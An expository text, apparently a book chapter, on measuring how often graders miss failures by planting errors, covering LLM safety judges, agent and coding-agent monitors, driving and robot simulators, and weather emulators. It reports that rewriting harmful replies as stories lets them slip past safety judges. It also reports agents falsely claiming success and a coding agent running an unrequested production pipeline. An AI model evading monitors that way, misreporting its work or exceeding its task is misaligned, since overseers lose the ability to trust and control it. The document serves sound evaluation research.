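At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 50 harmful outputs takes expert labels on about 50,000 randomly sampled outputs. An experimenter can instead create 50 failures, for example by spoiling 50 good outputs, and run the grader on those. The experimenter then knows the right answers in advance and can choose the number of failures, and so how precisely to measure the miss rate. Planted failures also don't depend on any grader's verdict, unlike the stress-test replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which researchers picked because existing judges got them wrong.

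Some of these experiments change a feature that should not matter, such as the style of a harmful reply, and check that the grader's verdict stays the same. The others insert a failure into a good output and check that the verdict changes.

### Changing the style of a reply

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled replies, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, as a bulleted list, as a formal news item and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched 99 to 100% of the time. Four safety judges graded every version and had the most trouble with the stories.

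| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original (of 50) | Missed as stories | Fine replies flagged, original (of 50) | Flagged as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The miss rate of HarmBench's judge rose from 12% (95% interval 4.5 to 24%) to 36% (23 to 51%). Both figures come from the same 50 replies, so the comparison is more precise than the slightly overlapping intervals suggest. The judge originally missed only six replies, so at most six could have gone from missed to caught. Even then, 18 would have gone from caught to missed, and chance alone gives a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. This increase is the largest of 12 changes (four judges and three styles), so the true increase is probably somewhat below 24 percentage points.

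The problem barely shows in accuracy, which fell from 83% to 75% on the balanced set. In a pool where one reply in a thousand is harmful, accuracy would have risen from 78% to 86% while the miss rate tripled, because the judge also flagged fewer harmless replies. Text that Eiras and colleagues designed to be misleading worsened the judges' performance more than any change of style.

Those four judges date from 2024. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested newer ones with a stricter method. They added a fixed sentence or two before or after each of 600 replies and left the reply itself unchanged, so nobody had to check whether a rewrite had changed the content. They also had most of the judges grade the unaltered replies three times, to measure how often a judge's verdict varied on the same reply. One judge's verdict varied on 4.8% of replies, a larger share than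 any of the added texts changed.

For five of the seven judges based on language models, no added text reversed more than 3.5% of the correct verdicts. The other two each had specific weaknesses. In the worst case, one addition reversed about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, but under 2% with different grading instructions for the same model. This is reassuring about most judges, but Zhou and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models and did not rewrite whole replies, so the results don't show whether newer judges still miss harmful replies told as stories.

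A judge can also fail to change its verdict when it should. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new context or a different definition of safety, which should sometimes change the verdict. The judges seldom changed it when the new information conflicted with what they already treated as safe. Steady verdicts are therefore not enough, because a grader also needs to change its verdict when the output gets worse.

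### Planting failures in good runs

The share of planted failures that a judge flags can be misleading by itself. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk that handles refunds, with a script that always follows the rules. A program then made one change at a time to the correct runs, producing 300 faulty runs of six types alongside 100 clean ones. A 14-billion-parameter model judged each run from the customer's request and the final reply.

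Four of the six faults, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, leave the final reply unchanged. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the identical replies from the matching clean runs just as often, so it hadn't detected the faults. A smaller judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gives it a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

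Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals it flags. This difference was zero on those four types. When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

The judge did badly on another type of failure, an invented promise added to the reply, catching only nine of 50. But the program had only four invented sentences to choose from. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, and caught the other three only once in 42 appearances combined. The 18% detection rate therefore applies only to these four sentences, and four others could have given a very different rate.

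In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in correct runs of medical agents in a simulated hospital record system. Six judges graded the faulty runs, the originals and 60 runs with harmless edits, such as a reordered field. The rates below are for judges that could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record system's responses.

| Planted error | Number | Caught by the benchmark's own grader | Caught by the average judge |
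|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 100% | 95% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 0% | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 80% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% |
| Lab value misreported | 60 | 100% | 49% |

The average judge caught 84% of the errors overall, but that figure depends on how many of each type Ghafouri planted. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% but passed every run that skipped a lab check. In nine of the 40 wrong "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but treated the error as unimportant.

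Only 12 of the 416 errors had the highest potential severity, and nine of those were tenfold overdoses. Five judges caught all 12. The sixth, MedGemma, missed four of the overdoses, although the general model it was built from, which lacks its extra medical training, missed none. A judge that misses none of 12 errors could still have a true miss rate of about 22%. Ghafouri assigned severity by rule, without review by clinicians.

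In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers to medical questions, and clinicians reviewed some of the errors. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and planted errors often left the score unchanged. One answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored about the same as the safe original. Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion checked the relevant fact, and did worse on errors that the rubric's writers had not anticipated.

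Twelve clinical reviewers read 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69% of the answers. So experimenters know what they changed, but not always whether the change matters. If a fifth of the planted errors are harmless and a grader rightly passes them, counting those passes as misses will raise a true miss rate of 10% to a measured rate of 28%.

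Some failures are also hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from notes summarizing medical consultations. In 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, the altered note failed a check, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the text no longer read naturally. In the finished set, eight judge designs scored a note with added or altered content below its clean version 79 to 94% of the time. For notes with omissions, they did so 50 to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when a model listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still found only 37% of the notes with omissions, at a false alarm rate of 6%.

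### Scoring severity instead of pass or fail

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests judges that grade how bad a failure is. A language model inserted failures into real sessions with coding agents, and a filter removed implausible results, leaving 2,904 sessions. The failures were of five kinds: exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of other safety and security problems. Sixteen models scored each session from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm).

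The reference scores came from a slower process in which several models were told which failure had been inserted and then reviewed each session. Apollo's staff adjusted this process until it matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the reference order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, 0.90 points. Averaging those two with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the rank correlation to 0.92. Averaging models from different companies generally helped more than averaging repeated runs of one model, because related models made similar errors.

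The models also differed systematically in how harshly they scored. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8, GPT-5.5 gave 7 and Opus 4.8 gave 5. In another, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, GPT-5.5 gave 7 and Opus 4.8 gave 3. A company that investigates every session scored 7 or higher would investigate both with GPT-5.5 and neither with Opus 4.8. Lowering the threshold for Opus 4.8 to 5 would correctly flag only the first.

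A severity score lets the user adjust the threshold to suit the judge and their own tolerance for risk, or read the 50 worst sessions, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict comes with the threshold already fixed.

Apollo did not publish miss rates or false alarm rates, and the two measures it did publish average over all sessions. Only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10, so a judge could score most of them far too low with little effect on either average. The judges also knew which kind of failure to look for, which a monitor in ordinary use often would not know. Apollo's main caveat is that the reference scores come from language models, so a judge that shares their mistakes will look better than it is.

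### Checking the whole chain

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Instead of planting failures, they had people read conversations generated with simulated customers. In one batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic check that decides whether a conversation passes had flagged none of them. In an earlier batch, the check had caught two of nine recurring problems.

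The check did not use the LLM judge's scores, so these figures don't show that the judge had a very high miss rate. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and all 220 passed.

Many of the judge's notes were probably false alarms, though. Two people who separately labelled 80 conversations found defects in 15 (19%) and nine (11%) of them, while the judge suspected a bug in 57%. Connecting the judge to the check would therefore probably have failed many good conversations. Planting a few obvious failures at the start of the process and looking for them in the final results would have taken little work and exposed the missing connection.

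### How realistic planted failures are

Mohammadi's experiment compared planted failures with natural ones. A real model handled 60 refund cases, and automatic rules found that it failed in 13, each time by stopping too early. The experiment also included 50 early stops planted by a program. The judge that checked each step caught 44 of the planted stops (88%) but only six of the 13 natural ones (46%), a difference too large to be chance. In the seven natural failures it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. None of the planted stops did this.

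Other comparisons also suggest that planted failures are easier to detect than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), automated reviewers did worse on real mistakes than on the contradictions planted in scientific papers for its *Contradiction Benchmark*. People who checked 50 of the contradictions rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences, which may make them easier to spot. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents falsely reported success without being prompted to by an experimenter. No judge had an AUC above 0.65 at telling these reports from true ones, whereas Ghafouri's judges caught 80% of planted false reports on average. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so realism may explain only part of that gap.

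People may find planted failures realistic even when the set doesn't cover the failures that actually occur. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote faulty student programs, and people took 84% of them for human work. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than real students' errors. But about two thirds of the model's errors were of two types, while 28% of the real ones fitted none of the named categories.

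*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) measures how many natural errors an error-planting program can reproduce. The researchers collected errors that models had made in step-by-step reasoning, went back to the point just before each one, and had the program generate 10,000 candidates there. Nearly all of the natural errors appeared among the candidates. This method works for short reasoning steps, but an exact match is very unlikely for a paragraph of bad medical advice. *FLAWS* (2025) has a model find a scientific paper's main claims and plant errors that undermine them, instead of using a fixed list of error types. This makes the errors more relevant to each paper, but they are still limited to those a model generates.

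Planted failures can also be faulty without anyone noticing. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had models write wrong answers in Turkish for judges to compare with correct ones. One judge picked the correct answer 64% of the time, against 96% on an English set. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items, and statistical checks only made the result look more solid. Reading the raw answers exposed the cause, a limit on output length that had cut many of the wrong answers to a few words. The gap vanished when Ballı removed the fault. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 planted items of each kind before calculating anything.

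### Combining planted failures with natural ones

Planted failures give a miss rate for each type, but the experimenter decides how many there are, so they don't show how common each type is in use. The overall miss rate depends on both:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of natural failures of type k) × (miss rate on type k)

On average, Ghafouri's judges missed 7% of the dose errors and 51% of the misreported lab values. Their overall miss rate would be 11% if nine in ten natural failures were dose errors and the rest were misreported values, and 47% if those proportions were reversed.

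The share of each failure type has to come from natural outputs. Suppose the judge flags outputs in ordinary use, and experts review every flag and confirm 50 dose errors and 10 misreported values. Dividing each count by the judge's detection rate for that type gives about 54 and 20, for a total of about 74 failures, of which the judge missed about 14. Because experts have already removed the false alarms, this method avoids the problem that makes the Rogan–Gladen correction unreliable at low prevalence.

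The calculation assumes that the judge catches natural and planted failures at the same rate. If experts confirm 60 of the early stops the judge flagged, and the judge catches 88% of all early stops, there were about 68. If it catches only 46%, the rate on Mohammadi's natural failures, there were about 130. A team can test the assumption on natural failures it found without the judge, such as through user complaints, and can base new planted failures on the ones the judge missed.

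The formula does not account for types of failure that nobody thought to plant. Checking a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed can put an upper bound on how common they are, but the bound is loose unless the sample is large. By the rule of three, finding none in n outputs gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on their rate among passed outputs.

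## Driving and robot simulators compared with physical tests

Engineers who test driverless cars can't plant failures as freely as the experimenters above, because a real pedestrian would have to step in front of a real car. They use simulators instead, which replace the road, the other traffic, the sensors and the vehicle's physics with models, any of which can be wrong.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the car passes tests it would fail on a real road. A simulator can also create false alarms, where engineers waste time on failures that never happen outside it. In the two-by-two table, with the physical test as the reference, false confidence is a miss.

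Engineers usually discover false alarms because they investigate failures and can stage suspicious ones on a closed track. False confidence is harder to find because simulated passes are numerous and nobody has a particular reason to recheck any one of them. Ordinary driving helps little, since dangerous situations are rare and deliberately creating them in traffic would endanger people. A software update can also make the evidence from earlier miles out of date, so Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would have to come from a system that stayed essentially the same throughout.

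### A pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same cases in a simulator and on a track. In every case, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The researchers randomly varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the stop lasted. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe.

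Fremont and colleagues then picked seven cases to test with a real car. Two had failed in simulation, three were marginal (they had passed but were close to cases that failed), and two had passed and were close only to other passes. The car was a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system, and a motor pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
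|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, marginal | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended with the car hitting the dummy. Overall, 62.5% of the runs of failing cases were unsafe, compared with 6.7% (one in 15) of the runs of passing cases. If the runs were independent and the simulator could not predict which were unsafe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. So the simulator was good at finding cases worth testing, which was its main purpose here.

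The track runs give much less information about how often a simulated pass is wrong. Five clean runs of the safe cases are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The simulator's miss rate depends almost entirely on how often simulated passes fail on the track, because about 1,268 of the 1,294 cases passed in simulation and only about 26 failed. If every case were run once on the track and 62.5% of the simulated failures turned out unsafe, that would be about 16 unsafe runs. If the simulated passes failed at the 6.7% rate in the table, they would add about 85 more, and the simulator would have missed 84% of all unsafe runs. That is too pessimistic, since most of the 15 runs behind the 6.7% used cases chosen for being close to failure. If only 0.1% of the passes failed, the simulator would have missed about 7%. The track runs are not enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

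More runs would, but eight people took half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day to do about 25 runs. Showing that the safe cases fail less than 1% of the time would take about 300 runs without a failure, or twelve such days, for one kind of right turn. The track tests left out a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the equipment could not easily reproduce them.

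Single track runs matched the simulator only loosely. In the third marginal case, the simulated car came no closer than 5.85 metres. Two of the three track runs had similar minimum distances, 5.73 and 6.36 metres, but the other was a narrow miss at 1.94 metres. The simulated distance alone would not have marked the case as risky, because it was larger than the 5.45 metres of one of the two safe cases. Fremont and colleagues had called the case marginal because of its neighbouring cases. A team that spent its track time only on cases with simulated distances near the 2.5-metre threshold, as the failure-boundary methods would suggest, would have skipped it.

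To measure the gap directly, they fed the recorded conditions from four track runs back into the simulator and simulated each run five times. Averaged over a run, the real and simulated paths of the car were about a metre apart. The largest difference within a run was 5 to 11, on a measure that treats one second as equal to one metre. The largest difference matters more for safety than the average, because collisions happen at particular moments. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed from one another, but much less.

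The track measurements also have flaws. The run that hit the dummy had a closest distance of 2.06 metres, while two runs with smaller distances, 1.58 and 1.94 metres, hit nothing. These distances are measured between centres, and a car is longer than it is wide, so the same distance can be a collision from the front and a near miss from the side. Test conditions can also differ from their labels. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at two facilities that make artificial rain for testing car sensors. With the equipment set to 50 millimetres an hour, one produced about 31 and the other about 39. A car that passes a heavy-rain test there may have driven only through moderate rain, so the result can give false confidence.

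### How researchers check driving simulators now

Lambertenghi and colleagues screened 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards and kept 235 that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 94% report some kind of validation or measurement, ranging from a drive on a public road to a comparison of how realistic two sets of images look. But only 132 (56%) directly compare simulated results with matching real ones.

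Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the measurements these studies compare into four main families: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Sensor measurements are the most common, appearing in 107 studies, while 34 studies measure safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use more than one family, and three use all four.

A study meant to improve a simulated laser scanner need not count crashes, so the low numbers aren't all a sign of poor work. But a good result in one family may not mean a good result in another. More realistic camera images may not change what the car does, and a small timing error may turn a pass into a fail if the car barely stops in time. To know which errors matter, researchers have to trace them from the sensor through the car's behaviour to the verdict, and it is unclear from the mapping how many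 studies do this.

Simulators that share a modelling error will agree on the same wrong result, so the alternative of running the same tests in several simulators has the same weakness as polling a panel of LLM judges. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing sets of paired simulated and physical runs, with counts for all four combinations of simulated and physical pass or fail. They also recommend keeping routine cases separate from borderline ones. The Fremont table is a small example of this kind of reporting. Most of the field falls far short of it, and four fifths of the 235 studies released no code or data.

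### Simulated and observed crash rates

Engineers can also check for false confidence without pairing individual runs, by simulating millions of miles of traffic and comparing the crash rate with the rate on real roads. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that few simulators have come close to the real rate. One earlier simulator produced plausible rates, but only after its designers corrected the raw numbers by several orders of magnitude.

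Chen and colleagues blame the way simulators model drivers. A typical model predicts how hard a driver will brake or accelerate, then adds random variation, usually from a normal distribution (the bell curve). Designers fit the model to recordings of real traffic, which consist almost entirely of uneventful driving. The fitted model looks right in ordinary traffic but produces extreme actions far too rarely.

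Chen and colleagues replace the bell curve with one that has a heavy tail. In their version, the chance that a driver's acceleration differs from the prediction by more than σ predicted standard deviations is

(1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

where a sets the scale and k, a negative number, sets how slowly the tail falls. For Waymo's driving data, the fitted values are a = 4.1 and k = −0.23. The chance of a deviation beyond ten standard deviations is then about 0.5%, whereas for a bell curve it is about 10⁻²³. Chen and colleagues report that simulated traffic with the new curve crashes at rates consistent with real statistics, for both human drivers and automated ones. They fitted the curve to ordinary trajectories and did not adjust it to match the crash rates, which makes the agreement better evidence than it would otherwise be.

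Their comparison probably exaggerates how much of the error comes from the bell curve's shape, though. They calculate that the curve understates the chance of deviations beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. If they used the standard bell curve, that means about 4% of real accelerations were that far from the prediction. At most 4% of any distribution can lie more than five of its own standard deviations from its mean, so their model's predicted standard deviations must often have been too small. A wider bell curve would have closed part of the gap, but its tails would still have been too thin.

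Even a simulator with the right crash rate needs many miles to test a driving system. American drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so collecting the 96 crashes needed to estimate a rate to within 20% would take about 50 million simulated miles for each version of the software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose reducing the mileage with importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 simulated miles. The tester makes this a hundred times more common and counts each crash that follows as a hundredth of a crash. The estimate remains unbiased and requires far fewer miles.

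But the estimate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in five times as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be five times too low, however many miles the tester simulates. Concentrating on dangerous situations could also mislead. The same framework cites a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The framework therefore adds a separate test of basic skills, such as following another car, at several levels of risk.

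A simulator can match the real crash rate and still produce unrealistic crashes. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that in two earlier programs for generating crashes, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating into the collision, whereas real drivers usually brake. A car that fails against such a vehicle may be failing in a situation that wouldn't occur on a real road. Their own program came closer to real crashes in the timing of the braking and in the mix of crash types, but some of that agreement is built in because the program takes real crash records and crash-type statistics as inputs. The comparison doesn't show how often crashes happen.

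### When averages rank robots correctly

Robot researchers mostly want to compare policies, the programs that turn what a robot's cameras see into movements. Testing a policy on a real robot requires people to reset the objects after every attempt. Several groups now replace the real robot with a world model, a video generator that predicts the robot's next camera image from its latest movement. The policy responds to each predicted image with another movement, so the whole attempt takes place in generated video.

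*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies this way in 4,186 attempts. Each attempt started from the first camera images of a real one in RoboArena, a large public comparison of robot policies, and ran for 30 seconds. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, then scored progress on the task from 0 to 5 from the video. The policies' average scores had a linear correlation of r = 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.970, but it fell to 0.922 when the judge scored only success or failure, because errors in the video can spoil an attempt that the policy was handling well.

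Even with only eight policies, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.94 to 0.998, so this is a strong result for choosing between policies. It is weak evidence about individual attempts. A simulator that decided each attempt at random, using the policy's real success rate as the odds, would match the real averages almost perfectly over hundreds of attempts, yet it could not show which tasks a policy fails or why. Jeon and colleagues do show video examples in which a policy picks the wrong object both in the simulator and in reality. These are better evidence, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate how often failures in the simulator match real ones.

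They also edited the starting images to look like spacecraft interiors, disaster sites and other places where testing is difficult, and found a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. The policies' ranking therefore hardly changed when the background did, but this is no evidence of how well any of them would work at a real disaster site, since nobody tested a robot at one.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks that included threading a rope through clips and putting a mug on a plate. For each task, they ran every policy from the same 20 starting positions in the world model and on the real robot. Average scores in the two settings correlated strongly on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on three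 of them.

Wang and colleagues correctly argue that this bias doesn't matter for picking the better policy, but it does matter for estimating how often the robot will fail. Twenty starting positions are also too few to find rare problems, because a failure that occurs from 5% of positions has a 36% chance of being missed. The positions came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the experiment didn't test the simulator on unfamiliar arrangements.

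A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still miss safety failures. In a hypothetical example, four policies each make 1,000 attempts on a real robot, and the simulator reproduces every attempt correctly except for collisions. When the real arm hits something, the simulated arm passes through it and finishes the task.

| Policy | Real successes | Real collisions | Simulated successes | Simulated collisions |
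|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 4 | 904 | 0 |
| B | 800 | 1 | 801 | 0 |
| C | 700 | 2 | 702 | 0 |
| D | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

The simulator ranks the four policies correctly by success, and the correlation between simulated and real successes is above 0.9999. Even for policy A, it correctly predicts the outcome of about 99.6% of individual attempts. But it misses all seven collisions, and the policy it ranks first has the most collisions.

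If one collision is as bad as a hundred failed attempts, B is the best choice and A ties for last. A correlation of success rates would not show this. A correlation of collision rates would require enough real attempts to measure those rates, and few robot studies run thousands of attempts for each policy.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Real trials can measure any bias in simulated scores. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, which applies prediction-powered inference with the simulator as the automated grader. The method simulates many test situations (combinations of an object and a starting position) and runs a small random share of them on the real robot too. It then uses these paired trials to correct the simulated average.

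SureSim's new feature is a confidence interval guaranteed to contain the true average at least as often as stated, for any number of trials and however bad the simulator is. Many confidence intervals rely on approximations that hold only for large samples, and robot studies often have just 20 to 40 real trials. The guarantee requires only that scores lie between known limits, such as 0 and 1, and that all the test situations come independently from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues compared SureSim with a method from self-driving research that lacks this guarantee, using one simulator setting as "reality" and another as the simulator. The other method's intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulations grew.

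The SureSim paper then reports tests on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on the other objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulations, the 90% interval for its average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would have taken roughly 75 to 80 real trials. For a second, more general policy, the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%. In both cases extra simulations soon stopped helping, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired differences between real and simulated scores.

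Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If the real scores have standard deviation s_R, the simulated scores s_S, and their correlation is ρ, this means

ρ > s_S / (2 × s_R)

When simulated and real results vary equally, their correlation has to be above 0.5 for the simulator to improve on real trials alone. It was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for the general policy. When Badithela and colleagues left out one of the general policy's four starting positions, which was hard both in the simulator and in reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim did no better than the real trials alone. So nearly all of the correlation came from the difference between the hard position and the other three, and among those three the simulator couldn't predict which attempts would succeed. Similarly, when policies differ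 widely in quality, a simulator that can only separate the very good ones from the very bad ones will still produce a high correlation across policies.

A team can therefore run a few dozen paired trials first, compute the correlation, and decide whether large-scale simulation is worthwhile. The policies behave partly at random, so the researchers used the same random seed in the real and simulated trials and averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real one.

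Their experiments didn't quite meet the conditions of the guarantee. The real objects were toys in the lab, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate library of 3D models, which the team had filtered to resemble the toys. If the library's objects are easier to grasp than the toys, the average simulated score will be too high. The paired trials won't correct this part of the error because they measure only the simulator's error on the toys.

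The guarantee is also about the average score, and it isn't much use for rare collisions. In the made-up example, the simulator never produces a collision, so if the team scores each attempt 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, every simulated score is 0. The SureSim estimate is then just the collision rate in the real trials, which is still valid but gains nothing from the simulations. Policy A collides in 0.4% of attempts, so 60 real trials have a 79% chance of containing no collisions. By the rule of three, zero collisions in 60 trials is compatible with a collision rate of up to 5%.

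Badithela and colleagues suggest that a future version could run more real trials where the simulator and reality are likely to differ most. For collisions, this would require knowing roughly where the simulator goes wrong. Crowded tables and thin or transparent objects would be sensible guesses. The team would have to reweight the results, as in stratified sampling, and keep some trials for situations where nobody suspects a problem.

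## Fast weather models checked against record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting is an unusually good place to test whether a fast substitute that does well on average also does well on rare, serious cases. Weather services have long made forecasts by solving the equations of the atmosphere on very large computers. An AI emulator is a surrogate model that uses a neural network to learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip. The emulator and the physics-based model can both be checked against the weather that follows, which is observed whatever the forecast was.

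Extremes are plentiful too. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature from 1979 to 2017 as the record to beat. In 2020, twice-daily readings broke these heat records 162,751 times, which is about 0.09% of all readings, close to the prevalence of harmful outputs in the example pool. (The heat records are not 162,751 separate events, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.)

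### Emulators on records and heatwaves

Zhang and colleagues compared three emulators, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all land readings in 2020, the emulators mostly had smaller errors. On the record-breaking readings alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The emulators forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

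Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, found a similar gap between average error and detection of extremes in forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. They tested six emulators and three physics models during six major heatwaves, and counted a temperature as extreme if it was at least two standard deviations above normal. None of the physics models had a lower average error than a forecast of the normal temperature. FuXi, the best emulator on this measure, had an error 8% below that forecast's, but it caught fewer than 10% of the heat extremes at most lead times. Its accuracy was about 95%, the same as for a forecast that never predicts extreme heat.

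The European physics model correctly forecast a larger share of the extremes than any emulator, although it predicted 15 to 20% fewer than occurred. An American model correctly forecast even more, about 37% worldwide at ten days, but its forecasts were too warm, and it predicted about 40% more extremes than occurred. Decancq and colleagues attribute the emulators' misses mostly to smoothing. FuXi's temperature maps lose much of their fine detail between day 10 and day 11, when a separate network takes over the forecast through day 15.

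Smoothing results from how developers train these models. Suppose that, based on today's data, a town has a one in four chance of reaching 42°C next week and will otherwise reach 30°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 33°C. If the old record is 40°C, an emulator trained to minimise squared error will not forecast a record, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A physics model simulates one possible future, so it will forecast 42°C about a quarter of the time.

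### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the cases where a record occurred rewards forecasters who predict records too often. Suppose a town reaches 42°C on 10 days out of 1,000 and 30°C on the others. One forecaster predicts 42°C every day. A more careful one predicts it on 14 days and is right on seven of them. A third never predicts it.

| Forecaster | Average error on the 10 record days | Threshold-weighted squared error, total | Brier score, total |
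|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a record | 0° | 43,560 | 990 |
| Careful | 3.6° | 320 | 6.5 |
| Never predicts a record | 12° | 40 | 10 |

Lower is better in every column. The first column makes the useless alarmist look perfect because it includes only days when a record occurred, and false alarms can't occur on those days.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). In their simulation, the observations had a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made forecasts from the best possible information, and another added 2.5 to each of them. The biased forecaster's mean squared error was ten times as large overall (6.96 against 0.67) but smaller on the highest 5% of observations (1.61 against 2.12). This reversal happens only when the outcome is hard to predict, because adding 2.5 to nearly exact forecasts makes them worse on extreme observations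 too.

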